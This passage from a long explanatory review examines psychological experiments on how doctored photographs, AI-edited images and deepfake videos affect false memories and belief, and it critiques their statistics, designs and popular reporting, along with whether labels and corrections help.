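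Andrews and Brewin then reanalyzed the replication's data and concluded that no participant had formed a fully false memory. According to Neuroscience News' *False Memories Are Harder to Create Than Once Thought*, many participants had described things that really happened to them or had expressed serious doubt about the invented details. Other evidence supports the replication team, since participants reported high rates of memory and belief when they rated themselves, and mock jurors tended to think that they were truly remembering.

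Only half of this criticism applies to the balloon study. Most small children get lost at some point, so an adult judged to have a false memory of it may be remembering a real occasion. A balloon ride is much harder to confuse with something else, and the students' families had confirmed that no ride took place. The objection about doubt does apply, because the six students with partial memories were on average 75% sure that the ride had not happened.

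Wade and colleagues (2018) have since argued that false beliefs and false memories differ in kind and that researchers should report them separately. They cited the Slime experiment, in which students said that their false memories felt like real memories but their false beliefs did not. By that standard, four of the 20 people in the balloon study formed false memories. Some of the others may have acquired a false belief, and several had a mental picture of a balloon ride that they did not trust.

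### Tiananmen and Rome

Doctored photographs of public events are common, but few people will ever see one of their own childhood. The experiment by Sacchi, Agnoli and Loftus bears most directly on iconic images. They showed 299 Italians photographs of the 1989 Tiananmen Square protest and of a 15 February 2003 march in Rome against the Iraq war. The participants were 19 to 84 years old, according to Live Science's *Fake Photos Alter Real Memories*.

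The doctored Tiananmen picture had crowds on both sides of the column of tanks. The researchers added riot police and a menacing, masked protester to the picture of the Rome march, which had been peaceful. They made the changes with Microsoft Picture It, a program for home users, according to New University's *Elizabeth Loftus and Memory* (2007). Each participant saw one picture of each event. Some saw both originals, and others saw one or two doctored pictures. They then answered questions about the events from memory.

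People who saw the crowded Tiananmen picture gave higher estimates of how many people had taken part and how many had been near the tanks. Those who saw the altered Rome picture rated the march as more violent and more negative, and recalled more clashes, property damage and injured demonstrators. They also reported on a questionnaire that they were less inclined to join future protests, but nobody checked whether they later attended any. The effects appeared in both younger and older adults.

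Nash counted 27 statistical tests of such questions across the paper's two experiments, and 16 gave a significant difference. If the pictures had no effect, one or two would be expected to differ by chance. The 16 results overlap, because anyone who thinks of a march as violent will tend to report more clashes, damage and injuries. In Nash's own experiments on British events, some of which used obvious fakes, far fewer questions showed a difference. The most reliable effect was on estimates of the number of protesters, which was also what the doctored pictures showed most directly. AI-edited pictures of protests also raised or lowered people's estimates of crowd size in the experiment *Seeing is Deceiving?*

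The Rome half of the study is the better test of memory because many of the volunteers may have had little memory of Tiananmen for a picture to change. The Rome march was the largest anti-war protest in Italy's history and took place only about a year before the study, so the volunteers had lived through the news coverage.

Mind Hacks' *Ministry of Memory Distortions* (2007), a psychologist's blog post about the paper, reports that the researchers asked people how familiar each photograph looked, as a discreet way of finding out whether anyone suspected it was fake. The original and doctored Tiananmen pictures seemed equally familiar. The doctored Rome picture seemed less familiar than the original, but nobody called it a fake when the researchers invited comments. Some people suggested that their memory of a peaceful march must be wrong.

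The people who made these remarks still remembered a peaceful march, but they had stopped trusting the memory because a photograph contradicted it. This is close to what psychologists call a nonbelieved memory. A questionnaire about how violent the march was cannot distinguish them from people who now picture masked men fighting the police, because both groups will give higher ratings.

The study compared the answers of people who had seen one version of a photograph with those of people who had seen the other. Nobody saw both versions, and the researchers did not establish what each person remembered before showing them a picture. Popular accounts often miss this. The textbook caption in Macmillan's *Which Is the Real Photo?*, for example, describes people who "remembered the original image correctly" and whose memories changed to include the crowds after they saw the doctored one.

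Such a comparison is a good way to show that a picture changes people's answers. It has one advantage over questioning the same people twice, which is that no earlier round of questions draws their attention to the details that matter. But it can't show what any individual believed beforehand, so it can't distinguish changed memories from first impressions.

UC Irvine's own notice, *Researchers find memory can be manipulated by photos* (2007), contains a different error. It reported that people who saw the altered photographs remembered the events as "bigger and more violent than they really were", but the study compared two groups of viewers with each other, not with what happened. For Tiananmen, a higher estimate could even be nearer the truth, because hundreds of thousands of people had filled the square in the weeks before the famous photograph of a single man.

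Live Science described the either-or design correctly, but its headline referred to altered memories. New University, a student newspaper, went further and wrote that photographs can alter the memories of entire groups of people. The researchers questioned individuals and did not study whether those people later persuaded anyone else.

### Five events that never happened

The third study tested whether a picture could make people remember a wholly invented public event. In May 2010 the editors of Slate invited readers to take a survey on notable political moments of the previous decade. Frenda, Knowles and colleagues, including Loftus and the Slate journalist William Saletan, analysed the answers of the 5,269 people who responded and published the study as *False memories of fabricated political events* (2013).

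Each reader saw four captioned photographs. Three were of real events, such as Colin Powell's 2003 speech on Iraq to the UN Security Council. The other, always shown third, was of one of five made-up events, which the survey software assigned at random.

| What the caption described | The picture | What really happened | Readers who "remembered" it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hillary Clinton airs an advertisement in 2008 linking Barack Obama to the pastor Jeremiah Wright | Still from a Republican advertisement, altered to look as if Clinton had approved it | She never aired one | 68% |
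| Dick Cheney rebukes John Edwards in a 2004 debate for mentioning his daughter's sexual orientation | Genuine photograph of the debate | The moderator raised the subject, and Cheney thanked Edwards for a compliment | 65% |
| Obama shakes hands with the Iranian president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, in 2009 | Altered photograph of Obama greeting another man | There is no record that they ever met | 47% |
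| Senator Joseph Lieberman votes to convict Bill Clinton of perjury in 1999 | Lieberman beside an altered tally of votes | He voted not guilty | 40% |
| George W. Bush entertains the baseball star Roger Clemens at his ranch after Hurricane Katrina in 2005 | Altered photograph of the two in a truck | Clemens never visited the ranch | 31% |

After each photograph, readers chose one of four answers: that they remembered seeing the event, that they did not remember seeing it but remembered it happening, that they did not remember it, or that they remembered it differently. Three percentages from this study circulate, and each rests on a different rule:

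- **50%** of readers (2,650) gave either of the first two answers about their invented event.
- **27%** (1,417) chose "I remember seeing this".
- **24%** (1,256) gave either of the first two answers and then, after learning that one of the four events was false, failed to pick it out.

The 27% of readers who said they remembered seeing the event came closest to having a false memory as psychologists use the term, though their answer is a little ambiguous. Frenda and colleagues took it to mean that they remembered seeing the event on the news, but the option did not mention the news. Another 23%, bringing the total to 50%, said they remembered the event happening but not seeing it. They may have had only a vague sense of having heard about it, which is closer to a false belief than to a recollection.

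The rate for the Cheney debate is inflated because the two men did discuss Cheney's daughter there and the photograph was genuine. A reader who recalled a tense exchange on the subject was misremembering who started it. The simple average of the other four rates is about 47%. The Clinton item also resembled something real, since there was a Republican advertisement about Obama and Wright, and readers may have remembered it but forgotten who made it.

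Some people, however, evidently remembered the invented event as part of their own past. One reader wrote of the Clinton advertisement that "it solidified my disgust with Mrs. Clinton as a candidate". Another, an Edwards supporter, remembered cringing when Edwards brought up Cheney's daughter.

Of the readers who had reported remembering the invented event, 53% identified it after being told that one of the four events was false, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. So roughly half of these readers either gave up the memory after a one-sentence warning or were already less sure of it than of the other three.

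Memories of two of the five events differed by political leaning. The odds of remembering Bush's holiday with Clemens were 3.2 times as high for liberals as for conservatives, while the odds of remembering Obama's handshake were 1.9 times as high for conservatives as for liberals. The Bush figure counts everyone who remembered the event, whether or not they remembered seeing it, but the Obama figure counts only those who remembered seeing it.

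Both estimates are also rough. Only 285 of the 5,269 readers called themselves conservative, which leaves fewer than 60 for each invented event. The 95% confidence interval for the Bush result runs from 1.4 to 7.3.

Frenda and colleagues explained the pattern by attitudinal congruence, the idea that people more readily remember someone they dislike doing something they disapprove of, or someone they like doing something they approve of. To test it, they told 205 people recruited online that the events had never happened, and asked them to rate how much they approved of each act and how easily they could imagine it. Liberals' and conservatives' congruence scores differed for the Bush and Obama events but not for the Clinton and Lieberman ones, matching the results from Slate. People also tended to find an event easier to imagine, more realistic and less surprising when their attitudes to the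 person and the act matched more closely. This second group reported no memories, so it supports the explanation only indirectly, and the researchers had devised the explanation after seeing the first results.

Readers who remembered more of the real events were also more likely to remember the false one. Frenda and colleagues suggest that political knowledge may make people more susceptible, perhaps because an invented event can fit with more of what they already know. A simpler possibility is that some people tick "I remember" more readily than others, whatever the event.

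The study also cannot isolate the effect of the photographs, because no reader saw an invented caption without one. As Nash notes, the photograph of Bush and Clemens might seem to prove that the two men spent time together, but only the caption placed their meeting in the days after Katrina. Strange, Garry and colleagues (2011) provide part of the missing comparison, finding that photographs beside false news headlines led people to say immediately that they remembered the events.

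### Timing, trust and guesswork

The Italian volunteers and the Slate readers answered moments after seeing the pictures. The New Zealand students had up to 16 days, but they had copies of the balloon photograph at home, and Wade showed it to them again when she asked her final questions. Someone who gives a higher figure for a crowd while the picture is fresh may have forgotten the picture a month later, or may have forgotten only that there was reason to doubt it. Nash raises the second possibility, in which doubts about a source fade and leave a hazy sense of familiarity. A test given on the same day would not detect either outcome.

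In each study, someone trustworthy also vouched for the false picture. The students had good reason to think the balloon photograph came from their family's collection, the Italians saw theirs in a university experiment, and Slate's editors introduced the invented events as moments they had selected from recent history. Experiments reviewed by Scoboria and colleagues show that people are more likely to believe an event happened when a relative or an expert vouches for it, so these rates probably overstate the effect the same picture would have on an anonymous Facebook page. Outside the laboratory, though, people may see a picture many times and hear friends repeat the story, and none of the three studies reproduced those conditions.

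Participants may also have guessed what the researchers wanted and gone along with it. Psychologists call the cues that make this possible demand characteristics, and their results demand effects. In the balloon study, an interviewer told students that memories often return with effort and asked for them again a week later, which made it awkward to keep answering that nothing had come back. As evidence that the students were not just complying, Wade's team relied on their surprise when they learned the truth. One said, "I still feel in my head that I actually was there", which is hard to explain as politeness. Sacchi and colleagues had the remarks that volunteers wrote on their questionnaires as evidence. The Slate survey did not ask readers what they thought it was for.

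Researchers disagree about how much demand effects matter in studies of memory distortion. Laney and colleagues (2008) reviewed the debate and found that some studies suggest demand effects should not be ruled out, while others show no sign of them. They proposed a check called the red herring technique, in which researchers give participants a false cover story and then plant hints of a second purpose, also false, so that suspicious participants will believe the second one is real.

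In a study of the 2011 royal wedding, Nash gave 217 British adults a cover story about monarchy and patriotism and included questions about the police as a red herring. Asked at the end what the study was for, 53% gave the cover story and 36% mentioned policing or security. Nash judged that only five people had guessed the real purpose and excluded them from the analysis. The rest still gave higher estimates of the number of protesters if they had seen a doctored photograph. Deliberate compliance is therefore an unlikely explanation for the effect found with public events. However, participants who were unsure of the answer may have relied on the photograph because they assumed the researcher had shown it to help them.

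## Experiments with AI-edited images and generated video

Sacchi and colleagues could not tell whether the altered pictures had changed people's memories or given them a first impression. Showing everyone the true picture first and the altered one afterwards avoids that problem. Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2025) did this in *Synthetic Human Memories*, using pictures they had edited with AI or turned into short videos. They reported that videos of AI-edited pictures led to 2.05 times as many false memories as the unedited originals.

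### Twenty-four pictures and a game of Pac-Man

The 200 participants lived in the United States, were 20 to 73 years old and took part online. The researchers told them that they would see some images and then "filtered" versions of the same images, and would give feedback on the filter. The session had four steps:

1. Participants flipped through 24 original pictures for two minutes, which left about five seconds for each.
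2. They played Pac-Man for two minutes.
3. They saw a second set of 24 pictures or clips, which carried a notice saying that AI had enhanced them.
4. They answered one question about each original, with a copy of the picture in front of them in which the researchers had masked the crucial detail.

The originals were copyright-free photographs of everyday, news and documentary subjects, such as politicians shaking hands or a portrait of a NASA astronaut. The researchers edited 12 of them with Photoshop's AI tools. The edits included changing a woman's expression and a runner's ethnicity, removing the signs of melting ice from a landscape, and adding a military vehicle to one scene and a stop sign to another. They left the other 12 unedited to check that the groups were comparable. They made the videos with Luma's Dream Machine, which turned each still into a five-second clip with AI-generated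 movement.

At the third step, a quarter of the participants saw the originals again, a quarter saw the edited pictures, a quarter saw videos made from the originals, and a quarter saw videos made from the edited pictures. A typical question was "Did you remember seeing the bride smiling in the original picture?" People could agree, disagree or say they were unsure, and they rated their confidence from 1 to 7. The researchers counted every wrong answer as a false memory, so even people who saw the originals twice had some.

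The table gives each group's averages for the 12 pictures that had an edited version.

| What people saw the second time | Wrong answers | Correct answers | Confidence in wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 2.27 | 7.94 | 4.54 |
| Videos of originals | 2.84 | 6.98 | 4.38 |
| Edited pictures | 3.77 | 6.47 | 5.03 |
| Videos of edited pictures | 4.64 | 5.26 | 5.41 |

People who saw edited pictures gave significantly more wrong answers than people who saw the originals twice. People who saw videos of edited pictures gave significantly more wrong answers than both the group that saw the originals twice and the group that saw videos of the originals. Turning pictures into videos made no significant difference to the number of wrong answers, whether the pictures were original or edited. The groups performed alike on the 12 unedited pictures, so the edits very likely caused the differences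 between them.

### What "2.05 times" means

The ratio comes from dividing 4.64 by 2.27, the average numbers of wrong answers out of 12 from people who saw videos of edited pictures and people who saw the originals twice. The error rate was 39% instead of 19%, or about one extra mistake for every five questions. Nearly half of the mistakes made by people who saw the videos would probably have happened without any alteration.

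A ratio also depends on how hard the questions are. If the people who saw the originals twice had made one mistake each, the same 2.4 extra mistakes would have produced a ratio of 3.4. If they had made four each, the ratio would have been 1.6.

Excluding "unsure" answers, people who saw videos of edited pictures were wrong 47% of the time, compared with 22% for those who saw the originals twice. Random guessing would give an error rate of 50%. The typical participant did not replace the original with the altered version in memory, because that would have pushed the error rate towards 100%. Perhaps people remembered the altered detail in some pictures and the original in others, or perhaps many forgot the original and guessed.

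The confidence ratings suggest that people were not purely guessing. Those who saw videos of edited pictures were significantly more confident in their wrong answers than each of the other three groups. Their confidence was 0.9 points higher than that of people who saw the originals twice. Pataranutaporn and colleagues report this difference as 1.19 times, but a ratio means little on a scale that starts at 1.

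They also compared three types of edit, and the conclusion depends on whether the comparison uses ratios or absolute differences. The figures are percentages of wrong answers.

| What the edit changed | Originals | Videos of originals | Edited pictures | Videos of edited pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 19.0 | 24.0 | 41.8 | 45.3 |
| Objects | 15.6 | 18.7 | 20.9 | 36.7 |
| Environment | 9.5 | 16.0 | 24.8 | 33.3 |

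Pataranutaporn and colleagues concluded that changes to the environment, such as the time of day or the background, distort memory most. They give the increase as 2.2 times, but their own averages make it 3.5 times. Both ratios are high mainly because people made few mistakes about the environment to begin with. Between the first and last columns, errors rose by nearly the same amount in all three categories, at 24 percentage points for the environment, 21 for objects and 26 for people. The figures for each category come from about three pictures, and the researchers presented them as exploratory, without significance tests.

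The pattern held across everyday, news and documentary pictures, with four edited pictures of each kind. Younger people made slightly more mistakes, about a third of an error more for each decade younger they were. Education, familiarity with AI filters, self-rated memory and scepticism towards the media made no reliable difference, although a small effect could easily go undetected in a sample of 200.

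### Five seconds per picture

Well-known images may be much harder to distort than the pictures in this study, at least for people who already know them. Someone who has known the Tank Man photograph for thirty years has seen it dozens of times and heard the story that goes with it. The participants had seen each picture once, for about five seconds, among 23 others. Many of them probably never noticed whether the bride was smiling, so if they saw her smile in the second version and answered yes, they filled a gap with the only information they had. People who saw only the originals still had a 19% error rate, which suggests that participants' memories of the pictures were weak.

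The delay was also very short. Participants saw the second set two minutes after the first and answered the questions immediately afterward. The researchers acknowledge that they did not test how long the errors last or whether correcting people removes them.

A third difficulty is that participants saw two nearly identical pictures within a few minutes and then had to say which one contained a detail. This is an especially hard test of source monitoring, the ability to remember where information came from. A person who gets it wrong misremembers the first picture but does not necessarily have a mistaken idea of the world, and may know that one of the two brides was smiling without remembering which. On Facebook, the reader of a post about an invented prisoner usually sees only one picture and has no original to confuse it with.

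Pataranutaporn and colleagues also want to know whether it matters who makes the edit, since people might forget that they altered a picture themselves. The only evidence so far about generated video is an anecdote. Longreads (2026) describes a user of Sora, OpenAI's video app, who faintly "remembered" climbing Mount Rushmore after watching a clip he had generated of himself doing so. He knew it had never happened, so this would be a nonbelieved memory, and it concerns his own life rather than a public event.

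### Film remakes that nobody made

The MIT team compared pictures with other pictures, not with a written sentence such as "the bride was smiling", so they could not say whether words would have worked as well. An earlier experiment on a lighter subject compared pictures with words.

In *Face/Off*, Murphy, Ching and colleagues (2023) asked each of 436 people, with an average age of 25, about six film remakes in random order. Four were real, such as the remakes of *Carrie* and *Total Recall*, and two did not exist. All six came with a short written description, and three also came with a clip. The clips for the invented remakes were deepfakes that amateurs had made and posted online, using software to put one actor's face on another's body.

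The table gives the percentage of people who reported a memory of each invented remake.

| Invented remake | Description only | Description and deepfake |
|---|---|---|
| *The Shining*, with Brad Pitt and Angelina Jolie | 39 | 40 |
| *The Matrix*, with Will Smith | 45 | 39 |
| *Indiana Jones*, with Chris Pratt | 44 | 42 |
| *Captain Marvel*, with Charlize Theron | 70 | 75 |

On average, 49% of people reported remembering an invented film. None of the differences between the two columns is significant, so the researchers found no evidence that the video increased false memories.

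The 49% includes people who said only that they had heard of the remake, which is closer to a false belief than to a false memory. The real *Captain Marvel* came out in 2019 and the invented remake supposedly in 2020, so some people who "remembered" the remake may have been thinking of the real film. *Total Recall* does have a remake, but only 43% of people given a description of it and 49% of those shown a clip claimed to know it, no more than for several of the invented remakes. Murphy and colleagues had no group that answered without any description, so nobody knows how many people would have claimed to know these films anyway.

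These problems affect both columns equally, though, so they do not undermine the comparison. A more serious objection is that more convincing deepfakes might have had a larger effect. When participants saw the clips again at the end, they rated them between 50 and 72 out of 100 for how convincing they were.

In the last part of the experiment, the researchers told participants that some of the films might be invented and asked how likely each was to be real, from 0 to 100. A clip raised the average rating of real films from 62 to 71 but made no difference for invented ones, which averaged 30 without a clip and 29 with one. This result suggests that fake footage may not make an invented film more believable to people who are on their guard. But these clips showed famous actors, and few people could spot a wrong face in a clip of a 1944 camp.

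### Words against video

Murphy's group had already found much the same with news. In *Deepfake false memories*, Murphy and Flynn (2022) showed 682 people invented news stories over two experiments, as text alone, with a photograph, or with a deepfake video. Some people reported remembering the events after seeing a deepfake, but deepfakes did not consistently produce more false memories than the other two formats. The stories were about public events, so they are a closer parallel to history than film casting is.

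These two studies are also nearly all the research on the question. For *Can deepfakes manipulate us?* (2025), Ching, Twomey and colleagues searched five databases in April 2024 for peer-reviewed experiments and surveys on how deepfakes affect beliefs, memories or behaviour. Of 2,004 papers, 22 qualified, and only these two concerned memory. Gillian Murphy worked on both studies and on the review, so a replication by another laboratory would be valuable.

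Only six of the 22 papers compared deepfakes with another format. The two on memory both found no advantage for deepfakes. The other four measured credibility, and their results conflict. Two on politics found that viewers considered deepfakes no more credible than text, while the other two found that people judged false messages more vivid and more credible as deepfakes than as text, or as text with a photograph.

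Ching and colleagues add that the Tiananmen experiment, like the balloon study, had no group that got the same suggestion in words. When Garry and Wade later compared the two methods for the balloon ride, 80% of participants given a written story formed false memories, compared with 50% of those shown a doctored photograph. Murphy and colleagues think an image may supply so much that viewers imagine little themselves, and so have less that they could later mistake for a memory.

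One result goes against this pattern. Murphy and colleagues describe a 2010 experiment in which Wade and others accused a participant of cheating in a gambling task. Some people saw a doctored video of the cheating, and others heard only that such a video existed. Those who saw it were three times as likely to sign a statement that they had witnessed the cheating. The video may have had more effect here because it served as proof of something that had supposedly happened in front of the viewer minutes before, and because it was compared with a bare mention of evidence instead of a detailed story.

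None of the 22 papers in the review tested people again later. Ching and colleagues consider this one of the largest gaps because doubts about a source may fade before the message does, a possibility Nash also raises. Psychologists call this the sleeper effect.

Soto-Sanfiel and Fu (2026), in *Deepfaking the Past*, had 332 Americans either read a first-person account by Albert Einstein or Marie Curie or watch a deepfake of the scientist telling it, then tested them immediately and a week later. Both times, readers remembered more of the account and considered it truer. Belief in the account declined in both groups over the week, but it fell faster among those who had watched the video, which is the opposite of a sleeper effect. A related experiment with 813 people, *Resurrecting Historical Figures*, found that people became more absorbed in the written version, which may explain these results.

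This is the closest thing to an experiment on generated history, but it measured how well people absorbed a story and whether they believed it, not whether they formed a false memory. A talking Einstein is also an obvious fiction to anyone who knows when he died, like the clips of Karl Marx lecturing.

Other work suggests that generated images may be less memorable than real ones, even to people who can't tell them apart. *Remembering the Unreal* (Atzeni, Santirocchi and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with 198 participants, who failed to distinguish real faces from AI-generated ones but later recognised the real faces better. PsyPost, a psychology news site, reported an experiment in which the damage deepfakes did to politicians' reputations had largely faded within a week. That experiment measured attitudes, which may fade faster or more slowly than memories of images.

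### Pictures that seem to prove a headline

Even if video has no special effect on memory, a realistic picture may still make a false claim easier to believe. *People are more susceptible to misinformation with realistic AI-synthesized images* (Guo, Zhong and Hu, 2025) studied this with 212 Americans and 40 pairs of pictures and headlines. Half of the pairs were real news photographs with true headlines. For the other half, the researchers wrote false headlines to match photorealistic images that people had made with the image generator Midjourney. The pairs covered animals, accidents, natural disasters and strange phenomena, but not politics or health.

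Participants first rated how realistic and surprising each picture was, and how strongly it supported its headline. Then they saw all the pairs again and rated their belief in each headline from 0 to 10. Belief averaged 4.1 for false headlines and 4.8 for true ones, so people did not distinguish them very well. Belief in a false headline was 0.36 points higher for each extra point of realism and 0.29 points higher for each extra point of support for the headline, but surprise made no difference.

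Guo and colleagues conclude that better image generators will probably make people more susceptible to misinformation. But the same people rated both realism and belief, so belief could instead be affecting how realistic the pictures seem. Someone inclined to believe that a whale swam up a river may find a picture of it more realistic. To show that realism causes belief, researchers would have to show some people a convincing picture and others a clumsy one with the same headline. They would also need a group that saw only the headline, to measure the effect of adding a picture.

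Inspecting a picture may also help a little. A further 150 people rated the same headlines without first judging the pictures. They believed the false headlines slightly more than the main group did (4.4 versus 4.1), but their belief in the true ones was no different. When the researchers told the main group which headlines were false, average belief in them dropped to 2.1, with about the same drop for realistic and unrealistic pictures.

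These findings all concern belief in news that people had not seen before. They roughly fit the case of an invented Auschwitz victim, whose name most readers would not recognize. They are less relevant to an altered version of a photograph that viewers have known since school.

### The missing experiment

As of early December 2026, no published experiment seems to have shown people an AI-altered version of a truly iconic photograph, or generated footage of an event they already knew, and then tested their memory of it. *Seeing is Deceiving?* comes close with its AI-edited protest pictures, but its result was about estimates of crowd size. The best evidence on famous images is still the 2007 Tiananmen and Rome study.

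AI-generated video has since become much harder to recognise than the clips in most of these experiments. Sarfraz, Mubashar Karim and Kim (2026), in *Synthetic Realities*, asked untrained viewers to sort real from AI-generated footage, including historical scenes. Viewers recognised 79% of the clips that software had animated from a still image, the method the MIT team used, but only 43% of those made from a text prompt. They also mistook about a third of the real footage for AI. Clips of historical scenes were easier to judge than clips of nature.

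*Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* used nearly 18,000 clips and found that videos from commercial generators were the hardest to spot. Reviewers correctly identified 53% of them, compared with 69% of the videos from open-source generators.

Neither study measured memory, but they show that a viewer today would often fail to notice that footage of a famous event was generated, whereas people who watched Will Smith in *The Matrix* had some chance of noticing that something was wrong. Repeating the Tiananmen study with a good video generator might therefore produce a larger effect than any reported so far, or the video might affect memory no differently from a false caption.

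### Realism, motion or suggestion

The MIT researchers varied editing and motion separately, so their effects can be roughly compared. Editing a still picture added 1.5 wrong answers out of 12, and editing a video added 1.8. Turning an unedited picture into a video added 0.6, and turning an edited picture into a video added 0.9. Editing therefore added roughly two to three times as many wrong answers as motion.

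Motion may still have some effect. People who saw edited pictures as videos gave significantly fewer correct answers than people who saw them as stills, and were more confident in their wrong answers. The study had about 50 people in each group, too few to confirm or rule out an effect of this size. Generating a video also adds false details, because the software has to invent what happened before and after the photograph, so part of the apparent effect of motion may come from those details.

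Researchers have tested realism even less. Ching and colleagues found that none of the 22 studies examined how a deepfake's technical quality changes its effect, and Guo and colleagues measured viewers' impressions of realism but did not control them. Knowing that an image or video is artificial does not seem to cancel its influence. Participants in the MIT study received a notice that AI had enhanced the pictures, and in the 2026 experiments reported in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, viewers who had received a warning still relied on what they had seen. Both results suggest that a fake may not need to be convincing to have an effect.

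Simple suggestion is the best-supported explanation. People reported memories of film remakes and news events about as often after reading two sentences as after watching a fake video. The traffic-sign experiments that Wiechert and colleagues repeated also used only words. Small visual details, such as a smile or a uniform, may be an exception, because few captions mention them and a picture shows them without drawing attention to them. A researcher could test this by telling one group that soldiers stood in the square, showing a second group a still with soldiers in it and a third group a video, and asking all three what they remember a month later.

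A video may reach more people than a sentence does, even if it affects each viewer no more. Among the papers that Ching and colleagues reviewed, one found that people were more willing to share deepfakes than cruder video fakes or fake audio, and two found that the greater vividness and credibility of deepfakes went with a stronger intention to share them. All three measured what people said they would do, and none tracked the sharing of real posts.

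## Whether labels, warnings and corrections protect memory

The simplest remedy for an altered picture is to tell people that it was altered. Such disclosure had helped in at least one other field, fashion photography, where women who looked at retouched photographs of models were more satisfied with their own bodies if a label identified the pictures as altered. Nash cites that result and designed his experiments on two British events to test whether disclosure also protects people's beliefs about the past.

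### Openly fake photographs

In the first experiment, 203 adults living in Britain each saw one of three pictures of the torch relay before the 2012 London Olympics. The first was a genuine photograph of a runner carrying the torch past cheering crowds. The second was a fake made from that photograph by a graphic artist, who added anti-Olympic placards and riot police and changed the runner's happy face to a worried one. The third was the same fake with a prominent text box in the corner that read "Note: This image has been Photoshopped".

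Nash's second and third experiments, with 174 and 217 people, used a photograph of Prince William and Kate Middleton driving past the crowds on their wedding day in 2011. The artist added anti-monarchy protesters and extra police, once carefully and once deliberately badly. In the bad version, some additions were the wrong size or colour, and a police motorcycle had no front wheel. In the third experiment, several additions also had coloured edges, as if cut from another picture. Separate volunteers rated how convincing the pictures were from 1 to 7. For the third experiment, they gave the bad fake 2.1, the careful one 5.9 and the genuine photograph 6.25.

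Everyone saw their picture twice and then answered questions from memory. The main question was how many of every thousand spectators had come to protest rather than support the event. There was very little disruption at either event. The table gives the median answer in each group.

| Experiment | Genuine photograph | Convincing fake | Openly fake version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torch relay (203 people) | 5 | 35 | 10 (with disclaimer) |
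| Royal wedding (174 people) | 3 | 11 | 10 (badly made) |
| Royal wedding, repeated (217 people) | 10 | 20 | 10 (badly made) |

In all three experiments, people who had seen either kind of fake gave significantly higher estimates than people who had seen the genuine photograph. The difference is significant even in the last row, where two of the medians are equal, because the test compares all the answers and more people in the bad-fake group gave high ones. One sentence in Nash's account of the third experiment reverses this result, but his tables and discussion both show that the fakes raised the estimates.

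To combine the experiments, Nash expressed each difference in standard deviations, a measure of how widely answers vary within a group. Convincing fakes raised the estimate of protesters by 0.70 standard deviations and open fakes by 0.50, both of which he calls medium-sized effects. A person who sees a convincing fake will give a higher estimate than a person who sees the genuine photograph about 69% of the time. For an open fake, the figure is about 64%. It would be 50% if the fakes had no effect.

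The fakes had less influence on everything else. Convincing fakes raised estimates of the number of arrests by 0.32, and unconvincing ones by 0.43. Convincing fakes also made the protesters seem somewhat more violent, but this result was no longer significant under a stricter test that Nash applied because he had asked so many questions. On the other seven questions he asked in more than one experiment, such as how supportive the public had been of the wedding, neither kind of fake made a significant difference.

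Nash predicted that open fakery would weaken the effect without removing it, but he concluded that it had not reliably weakened it. The warnings may still have helped. Estimates of the number of protesters were lower for the open fakes than for the convincing ones in every experiment, and the disclaimer on the torch relay picture brought the median most of the way back to the figure for the genuine photograph. The pooled difference was 0.20, with a 95% confidence interval from zero to 0.40, so a warning might remove more than half of the effect on these estimates, or none of it.

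Some people may also have missed the disclaimer or misunderstood it. When Nash showed the labelled picture to 32 other volunteers, 27 could repeat the gist of the note afterwards, so perhaps one person in six had not taken it in. Others may have thought "Photoshopped" meant only that the colours had been brightened. Nash made the bad fakes to address these objections, but they do so only partly. Someone who notices a motorcycle without a front wheel knows the picture is unreliable, but may still assume the protesters were there.

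None of the versions mentioned that there had been hardly any protesters. Like a typical "made with AI" label, the disclaimer cast doubt on the picture without describing what had actually happened.

### Why an open fake can still change answers

Nash proposes two explanations for the effect of the open fakes, though he did not test either directly. The first is familiarity. After seeing protesters and riot police, even crudely pasted ones, people find it easier to think about unrest, and they may mistake this ease for a sign that they have come across unrest at the event before. Nash cites other experiments in which people were more likely to accept a trivia claim when a photograph on the same topic appeared beside it, even though the photograph contained no evidence for the claim.

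The second explanation is that the fake brings to mind mental images of unrest that people saw elsewhere or only imagined. Journalists had speculated before both events that protesters might disrupt them, so some participants may already have imagined the scene that the artist later drew.

Forgetting the source is an unlikely cause, because these participants answered moments after seeing the picture. Nash also doubts that they were trying to please him. Hardly anyone in the third experiment guessed its purpose, and a participant in an earlier experiment commented, "Strange that people came to protest, being violent. Unsure of the study aims".

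People may also be guessing. Those who have no idea how many protesters there were may see even an absurd picture and reason that there must have been some protest to exaggerate. In that case the fake would have changed a guess rather than a memory, and a longer label that also gave the true number would probably correct it.

In an earlier study by Nash and two colleagues, the credibility of doctored videos accounted for most, but not all, of their effect on people's beliefs. Labels act on credibility, but they are less likely to affect familiarity, which also grows with repetition. In research on the "illusory truth effect", people who saw a false statement several times came to believe it more, even when the researchers had identified its source as unreliable. Facebook users who repeatedly scroll past the same AI-generated portrait are in a similar position, whether or not it is labelled.

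### What remains after a correction

The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget vividly remembered someone trying to kidnap him as an infant. Thirteen years after the supposed attempt, he learned that his nanny had made it up, but he could still "remember" it. *Creating Non-Believed Memories for Recent Autobiographical Events* (Clark, Nash et al., 2012) gives this as perhaps the best-known example of a nonbelieved memory. In a survey the paper cites, nearly a quarter of 1,593 undergraduates reported having such a memory, and the most common reason they gave for no longer believing it was that someone had told them the event never happened.

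That is also what a fact-check does, so Clark and colleagues tried to produce nonbelieved memories by correcting false ones. Their experiment had 20 participants and three sessions:

1. Each participant watched a researcher perform 26 simple actions, such as saluting or rubbing the table, and copied each one while a camera filmed them both. After the participant had left, the researcher filmed himself performing two more. The team then combined this footage with shots of the participant looking on, so that the participant seemed to have watched these two actions as well, and therefore to have copied them.
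2. Two days later, participants watched a three-minute video that included the two fake clips. They then rated, from 1 to 8, how strongly they remembered performing various actions and how strongly they believed that they had.
3. About four hours after that, the researchers told them exactly which clips were fake and asked for the ratings again.

| Average rating | Belief before correction | Belief after | Memory before correction | Memory after |
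|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions they had performed | 7.15 | 6.48 | 7.30 | 6.48 |
| Actions in the fake clips | 5.93 | 2.63 | 5.78 | 3.73 |
| Actions neither performed nor shown | 2.20 | 2.83 | 2.33 | 2.55 |

After the correction, people believed in the fake actions no more than in actions that nobody had suggested to them. Memory recovered less well. The video had raised the memory rating for the fake actions 3.45 points above the rating for unsuggested ones, and the correction reduced that gap to 1.18 points, about a third of its original size.

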